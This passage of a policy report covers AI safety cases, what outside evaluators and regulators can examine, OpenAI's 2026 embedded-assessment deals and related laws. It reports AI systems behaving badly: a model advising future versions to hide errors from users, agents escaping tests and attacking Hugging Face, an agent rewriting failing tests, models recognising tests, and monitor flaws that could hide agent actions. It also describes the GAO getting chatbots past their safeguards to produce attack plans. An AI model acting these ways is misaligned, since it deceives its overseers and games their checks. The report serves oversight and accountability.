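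Other recommendations concern who decides. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news article, reports a recommendation that several senior people, such as the head of the research team, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and that each be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An automatic pause might have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when staff saw warning signs but did not stop the tests.

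However, a leader can hold a veto without understanding the case. Three leaders who have read the same polished summary provide little more protection than one. Making them answerable for the case gives them a reason to study it, although the same performance review may also reward them for finishing the run on time. The guidelines would work well combined with the method of Barrett and colleagues, so that each leader had to pass the kind of test described above before approving a run.

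Under the guidelines, staff would also write dissents in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how, which is a search for defeaters. Most of the other items are good practices, but a developer could follow all of them without ever stating how much risk remains. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that adopting the guidelines in full would be a great improvement on the present, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on lists of risks, and he would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when something prevented it.

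By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, stating in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company describes the outside assessments it agreed to that month as a complement to these cases.

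OpenAI also explains that its argument changes as a model moves from training to real use. During training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. Once people use the model for real work, with wider access, the argument depends more on alignment. A mistake would then affect more people, and the evidence for alignment comes largely from tests that a model may recognise.

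### Whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast

AI developers have little data comparable to the decades of records that aircraft engineers can use on how parts fail. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the speed of change has also prevented any stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier models. A safety case could therefore make a guess look like a calculation. For example, one of RobotCorp's safeguards would have searched for harmful behaviour spread over several code changes, each harmless by itself. Nobody had used such a safeguard before, so the team had no earlier results on which to base a target.

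A safety case can also go out of date. RobotCorp's safety case covered three months and a particular combination of model, software and permissions. After an update, the agent could only propose changes until it had passed the checks again. If a company updates its agent every four weeks and the checks take two weeks, its customers will have the full product only half the time, while a rival that skips the checks can offer it without interruption.

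A developer can reuse some of this work after each update. For the coding agent, the company would have to repeat the 10,000 tests but could keep the results of its practice shutdown. It could keep the reviewers' figure only if the new agent's mistakes were no harder to spot. A case that rests mainly on safeguards around the model should therefore need less revision after an update than one that rests on the model's own behaviour. This advantage shrinks as models get better at evading safeguards, and Barrett and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable models will soon be unable to argue instead that their models are incapable of serious harm.

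Without a safety case, even an imperfect one, decision-makers usually rely on the same evidence and leave their assumptions unstated. When the company wrote its assumptions down, it found that repeated attacks alone would exceed the limit and that the whole argument depended on stopping the agent within two days. It could learn this in an afternoon, without a settled science of AI risk. The danger is that someone will quote the total of 4 in 100,000 without the assumptions behind it.

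Developers also have to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new case. OpenAI has since proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It would set the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

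A coding agent could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next level, unless the other evaluations detected the change. It could also become more dangerous even if the model did not change, for example if a customer let it work on live servers instead of a copy. The company would do better to review its case whenever one of the listed assumptions stops being true, and to assign someone to check them every week.

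## What outside evaluators need to see

The company with the coding agent wrote its own safety case, chose the tests that support it and decided when it had tested enough. An outside evaluator can check only the parts of that work that the company lets her see.

### Five levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send prompts and read the answers. An auditor with only this access has to look for faults by trying one input after another, and she learns little about their causes. With white-box access to the weights and internal activity, she can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities the model did not show. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access to information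 about how the company built, tested and uses the model.

Dividing these kinds of access further gives five levels, shown here for the coding agent:

| What the evaluator can see | A claim she can check | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | The agent carries out about 5 per cent of disguised harmful requests | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| The model without safeguards | The agent can solve half of the 40 break-in tasks | Whether it held back on the other half |
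| Internal activity and weights | Further training does not reveal hidden skill at break-ins | Which part of the original training produced a behaviour |
| Training data and records | The company did not train the agent on the tests it reports | Whether staff noticed warning signs and acted on them |
| Staff and incident files | The company can notice a problem and stop the agent within two days | Anything that nobody recorded or is willing to mention |

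The order roughly follows how much the company has to reveal, but an evaluator can have one level without those before it. For example, she might read incident files without seeing the weights.

Evaluators can settle some claims only with a particular level of access. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist being shut down, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that a model may do well on a shutdown test because its developer trained it to pass that test. He says an outsider needs the training data to find out. CyberScoop reports that developers have given government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data.

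A model tested without its safeguards may act in ways the test did not intend. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests use lowered safeguards. An evaluator who asks for such access therefore needs an environment that can contain the model.

An outside evaluator also needs access to the version that will be released. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's earlier results therefore could not confirm that the fix worked.

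### Evidence since 2024

The auditing games with planted faults give mixed support for white-box access. The evidence that evaluators need training records and company files is stronger.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, for deception, scheming and sabotage around its release in July. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). OpenAI has reported that during training Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). The two findings are compatible, because Apollo was comparing models and Sol may have been doing this less by the end of training. Still, an evaluator who saw only the finished model, and not the training records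 containing the instructions, could easily have missed the behaviour.

Records of internal use can reveal other failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began limited use of a model built for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had added tests and monitoring. An outsider who repeated the original tests would probably have missed them too.

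The most direct evidence comes from a trial of deeper access between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone sending prompts to the public product would have had little chance of finding that weakness. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

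Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst harm could occur while the company uses the model internally, and much depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings. Models may also recognise the tests. Apollo wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo's *All Science Papers* proposes that they review intermediate versions of the model, training tasks, reward signals and data, and how the developer responded when something looked wrong.

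### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under September's voluntary White House Accord.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Relevant code, data and training records, and intermediate versions of agreed models |
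| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed | Intermediate versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |
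| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems, through its own interpretability tools |

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates reviews of a developer's own tests from assessments that use independent methods. Transluce is mainly doing the first, although it can also run some of its own tests. METR can set its own priorities, which gives it a better chance of finding something OpenAI had not thought of, but only within the chosen training run.

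Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks from early December. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the terms give no duration for METR or Goodfire. OpenAI and METR also intend to assess OpenAI's monitors but have not settled the scope. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access and with information on how test results affect release decisions.

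Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

To test the first claim, evaluators need to see the reward signals and training data. The second requires access to the models and enough time to try to provoke them, and the third requires records of internal use. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence if the monitors cannot detect them.

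OpenAI has limited the assessment to agreed models and periods, which matters most for the third claim. Suppose a model attempted subversion three times in a year, at unrelated moments, and Apollo could read the records for only three months chosen at random. Apollo would miss all three attempts about 42 per cent of the time (0.75<sup>3</sup>). A clean result would be good evidence about those three months but much weaker evidence about the year. If OpenAI influenced the choice of months, the chance of missing all three could be higher.

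### Employee-level access

After Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. In October METR had asked that evaluators ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR's and Transluce's statements support its criticism on this point.

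Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks her managers ignored a warning would probably hesitate to tell Apollo under that rule.

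Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them involved sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees more reluctant to talk. He considers the evaluators well chosen and the work valuable, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

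OpenAI says it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no agreed standards for embedded assessments yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek formal confirmation of things they hear informally. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. That concern is reasonable, since METR has tested Anthropic's models and Apollo has tested Meta's.

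The July trial shows that a company can deal with part of this problem without restricting what an evaluator sees. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. These precautions make it harder to take code away, but an evaluator can still remember an idea. OpenAI's protocols for the new agreements also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Once an evaluator has passed the company's screening, security seems a weaker reason for the company to choose which employees she may question about a failed alarm.

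Evaluators need some secrecy too, because a developer that sees their test questions could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This keeps prepared tests secret, but evaluators who review incident files still need access to those files.

Anthropic made its pledge first and said it would set up an embedded programme. WXPR cites a recent report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development as an example of what outside evaluation can reveal. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 also concerned AI research. To fulfil its pledge, Anthropic would also have to let evaluators investigate alignment, read internal records and question staff much as an employee could.

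### Time, payment and freedom to publish

Outside evaluators need time to read records as well as access to them. METR's team of three had six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each investigator had read one item a minute for eight hours a day, they would have covered about 8,640 in total, or 12 per cent. The team relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

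The coding agent presents the same problem. Suppose it rewrites a failing test in one task out of 10,000. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tasks through the public interface has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. The company's replay of 200,000 tasks contains 20 cases, but if she reads 1,000 of those records at random, her chance of seeing one is only about 10 per cent. A program that picks out every changed test could find most of the cases in an afternoon. She therefore needs permission both to read the records and to run her own tools on them.

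Deep assessments also take longer than the four weeks the company has. Even Transluce's six-week pilot would end two weeks after the rival's release, and Apollo's four-month assessment would end about three months after it. The company would have to invite evaluators while it was still training the agent, or limit the release until they had finished.

Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes one reason to be lenient, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's consent for the larger assessment it hopes to do next year. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire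 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still help OpenAI build a safer model, but it will give outsiders less evidence of whether OpenAI succeeded.

The agreements give Apollo and Transluce considerable freedom to publish unfavourable findings. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential material from all three, but has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood had less freedom after the July trial. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

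Two important restrictions remain on what the evaluators can publish. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in such a model and none in the released ones, its public report could show no serious faults. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but customers and other developers would not learn of the fault from Transluce.

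Apollo may already have run into the limits of its agreement. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. An inconclusive report should not reassure anyone about the four claims, but it would show which questions remain open.

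### A checklist for reading an outside evaluation

These questions help a reader judge whether an evaluation that found no problem could have found one:

1. What claim did the evaluator set out to test? OpenAI itself recommends that reports specify this.
2. Did she test the version that customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards? If the company changed the safeguards afterwards, did she test them again?
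3. Did she use her own methods or only review the company's tests? A review can show that a test was poor, but may not reveal the fault that the test missed.
4. Would the fault have been visible at her level of access? She can't learn from the public interface that staff ignored an alarm.
5. Who chose the models, periods, records and employees? A clean result applies only to what she could examine.
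6. How much did she examine, and how much of that did she leave to AI agents? Did anyone plant faults to find out how many her method would miss?
7. Could the model have recognised her tests?
8. Who paid her, who approved her staff, and does she need the company's permission to come back?
9. Could she have published a serious finding about any model she saw? Does she explain what the company withheld or removed?
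10. Did she finish while the company could still delay or restrict the release?

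## What regulators must know and what the law lets them demand

A regulator who receives the company's safety case and an outside evaluator's report has to judge both. She will never know the coding agent as well as the engineers who trained it, and she has several other developers to watch. So she has to choose what to understand herself, then check whether the law lets her learn it.

### What a regulator can leave to others

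The regulator can rely on specialists to run the break-in tests, train the probes and read the records of the agent's work, on the same terms as the executive relies on her engineers.

The regulator has to question the safety case herself. She might reuse some of the questions used to test the executive, such as what happens if the company needs four days to stop the agent instead of two. She can follow the answer without knowing how a network repairs a program. She should also ask who chose the limit on harm, because how much the public should put up with isn't a technical question, and the company has an interest in the answer.

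The regulator also has to know enough to commission a test. The company's tests found that the agent carries out 5 per cent of disguised harmful requests. After a release, she could hire testers to sign up as ordinary customers and send 60 such requests. If the company's figure is right, about three should succeed, and nine or more would succeed less than once in 100 such tests. A result that high would give her good reason to ask for an explanation. To order this test, she only has to specify the claim, the version of the agent and the result that would change her mind.

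Recognising a missing test is harder, since it is easy to overlook in a well-written safety case. A regulator can list the ways the agent could do serious harm before reading the company's document, then compare the two. Knowing how tests usually go wrong also helps. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether it had booked the right flight, but it may have made a huge mistake on the way. A regulator who knows this will ask for records of the agent's steps when a company offers only a success rate.

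### What each law requires

The regulator can ask whether each law or framework requires the developer to test the system, explain it, let outsiders review it, or get approval before release.

The European Union's AI Act requires the most. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and must try to make them fail.

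The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) details how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign it promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", with enough elicitation to guard against sandbagging. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter.

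Signatories also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining in detail why they consider its risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. This covers much of what a safety case contains, and comes closer than anything in the American texts to a standard based on understanding. A company can release a model without the Commission's approval, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

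California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. If it breaks its framework or misleads people about it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than an average day's revenue for any of these companies.

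New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, groups the amended act with California's law as mainly requiring companies to assess and disclose their risks. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

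Illinois has gone further than either with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The law requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to have a framework or an annual audit until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

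In September California passed two further laws about auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a commission to publish standards for the assessments themselves. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The state could investigate auditors and remove them from the register, according to a CalMatters digest of the bill.

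At the federal level everything is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a model does well enough on the test to count as "covered", the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before the first "trusted partners" receive it. The coding agent solved half of its break-in tasks, so it might well be covered. If the government took the full 30 days, even the first trusted partners would not receive the agent until two days after the rival's release.

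The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money.

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The news agency has since noted that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

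| Law or framework | Testing | Explanation | Outside review | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required, to the state of the art | Signatories give reasons for accepting the risk | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | The developer designs its own assessments and must follow its framework | Summaries of assessments and results | The developer only has to state how far outsiders took part | No |
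| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer's own assessments | Disclosure of how it manages risks | No audit duty | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | The developer's own assessments | Summaries of assessments | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Voluntary, for cyberattacks only | No | Government agencies test the model if the developer agrees | No, but up to 30 days' early access |
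| White House Accord | Internal controls, voluntary | No | External auditor, voluntary | No |

### Internal deployment and other gaps

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, but its framework must still cover the risks of internal use. It must also send summaries of any assessment of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The public cannot see the summaries, and the act doesn't give the office power to demand the tests behind them. Illinois requires similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

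Suppose the company gives the coding agent to 2,000 of its own engineers, who each set it 100 tasks a day. In 90 days, the agent will carry out 18 million tasks. Even if it does serious harm in one task out of 20,000, the highest rate tolerable for a limited release, it will do so about 900 times before the company has to send the state a summary.

The European law has a similar gap. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although signatories of the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a law that regulates only release would not have covered it.

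California's SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, even if it happened during internal use, and within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Illinois allows 72 hours in ordinary cases. But California's definition is narrow. If nobody is hurt, an incident counts only if it does more than $1 billion of damage in one of the ways the law lists, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could probably argue either way about whether the July attack meets this definition. If a coding agent destroyed a hospital's records and caused $200 million of damage, without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident would not meet it.

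None of the American texts requires a developer to explain why its model behaves as it does. Europe's standard for evaluations rises as methods improve, but it can't require a method that nobody has, such as a reliable way to detect that a model has silently recognised a test.

Annual audits also lag behind releases. If a company's releases are spread evenly over the year, the average one comes six months before the next audit. The auditor may find that the company skipped a test, but customers will have used the agent by then.

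### The government's own testers

The right to test a model is of little use to a regulator without staff to test it. Britain has invested the most in this. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article. In October the government announced another £120 million for it (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*, 2026).

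The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times the funding, because it counts half of a $10 million government loan as part of the American centre's funding this year. It adds that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

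Congress is considering a bill that would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that he thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the same hearing that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

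The centre also lacks independence. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By October it planned to have three senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some expect this to bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that officials will tone down its findings to suit the industry.

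Neither the British institute nor the American centre can stop a release. Transformer points out that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The American centre may have reported weaknesses privately, but without published reports, a state regulator can't use its work to check a developer's claims.

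She may learn more from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the company Scale AI. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports the results for about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, chance can shift a score by about four percentage points either way, so the gap between typical and best is real, but the test can't reliably rank two models that are two points apart.

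Models usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The researchers expected more refusals when models identified high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. A regulator could ask a developer what does trigger its safeguards. The scores don't measure how much a novice could achieve with a model's help. Measuring that requires a trial with people, like the one in the biology laboratory.

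The questions are unpublished, so developers can't train their models on them. This is the main reason for a government to own its tests. Using a contractor also gave the centre expertise it would have struggled to hire. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so the centre should have someone else check the results for Meta's models.

### A covert test by Congress's auditors

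A government can also test products without asking their makers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario meant to cause mass casualties and two to one meant to cause economic damage. All four at first refused requests or applied other safeguards, but the investigators got past these and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. With the help of outside experts, the GAO judged the plans largely viable. It did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

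Kevin Walsh of the GAO concluded that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The test supports that claim well. All four attempts succeeded, which would happen only about one time in 20 if the chance of success were 47 per cent per chatbot, so the true chance for investigators like these was probably higher. But this calculation assumes the four attempts were a fair sample, and the GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

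It is less clear how much the chatbots added to the danger. The investigators also drew on other sources and their own experience, and no second group tried to make the same plans with an ordinary search engine. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this point and the GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful. The companies also said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and got more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this. The GAO could check by repeating its test without the company's permission, but only after release, because it used the products as a customer would.

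### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

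OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. The company points to its published technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta's choice of older laws makes sense, since SB 53 allows only fines of up to $1 million per violation, and its definition of an incident may not cover the attack. A court order would affect OpenAI more than a fine of that size.

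The suit also suggests that information is hard to get after the event. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. In his complaint, he says OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). His office counts at least 80 incidents and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Four months after the attack, the state says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem.

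### Trust but verify, approval or liability

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues for California's approach. It says the law should let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose their evidence and give public bodies the power to check it. Its reasons are that companies hold much of the expertise and that the technology changes too fast for a legislature to choose the right tests in advance. For example, a law that required testing on SWE-bench Verified would now be out of date, because OpenAI has abandoned that benchmark.

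So far California has relied more on trusting AI companies than on checking what they report. The companies write the summaries the state receives, and they don't have to hire an auditor. The Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois's audits will help, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can pass a company whose framework is weak.

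The best argument for requiring approval before release is that it gives the regulator leverage. A company will answer her questions quickly if it can't sell its agent until she is satisfied. Approval also comes before the harm, which matters most when nobody can reverse the release. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release (Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026)).

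A regulator could keep up with major AI releases if it had enough reviewers. If 12 companies each released four major models a year, and ten reviewers spent six weeks on each model, the work would take 2,880 person-weeks a year, or about 63 full-time reviewers. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $19 million a year, plus computing. This is more than CAISI's whole budget but a small sum for a national government. The companies would also have to wait six weeks for each decision, unless the reviewers started before training ended.

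Agreeing on what a model has to do to pass would be harder. The United States has already had something like approval without a published standard. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the decision on Mythos and Fable resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders, and that the centre's technical tests seem to have had little effect. A developer can't prepare for a decision made this way, and the public can't tell whether it made anyone safer.

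Liability doesn't require the regulator to understand the system in advance. If a company has to pay for the harm its agent does, it has a reason to look for faults that no official would think of. The company also knows better than anyone what another week of testing would cost and what it might find. SB 813 would help courts judge whether the company took enough care by making an audit to the state's standards relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

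A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose further testing costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The testing prevents $25 million of expected harm, so it is well worth the money. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, however, it saves only $2.5 million in expected damages and has no financial reason to run the tests. Liability also depends on the victim finding out who caused the harm.

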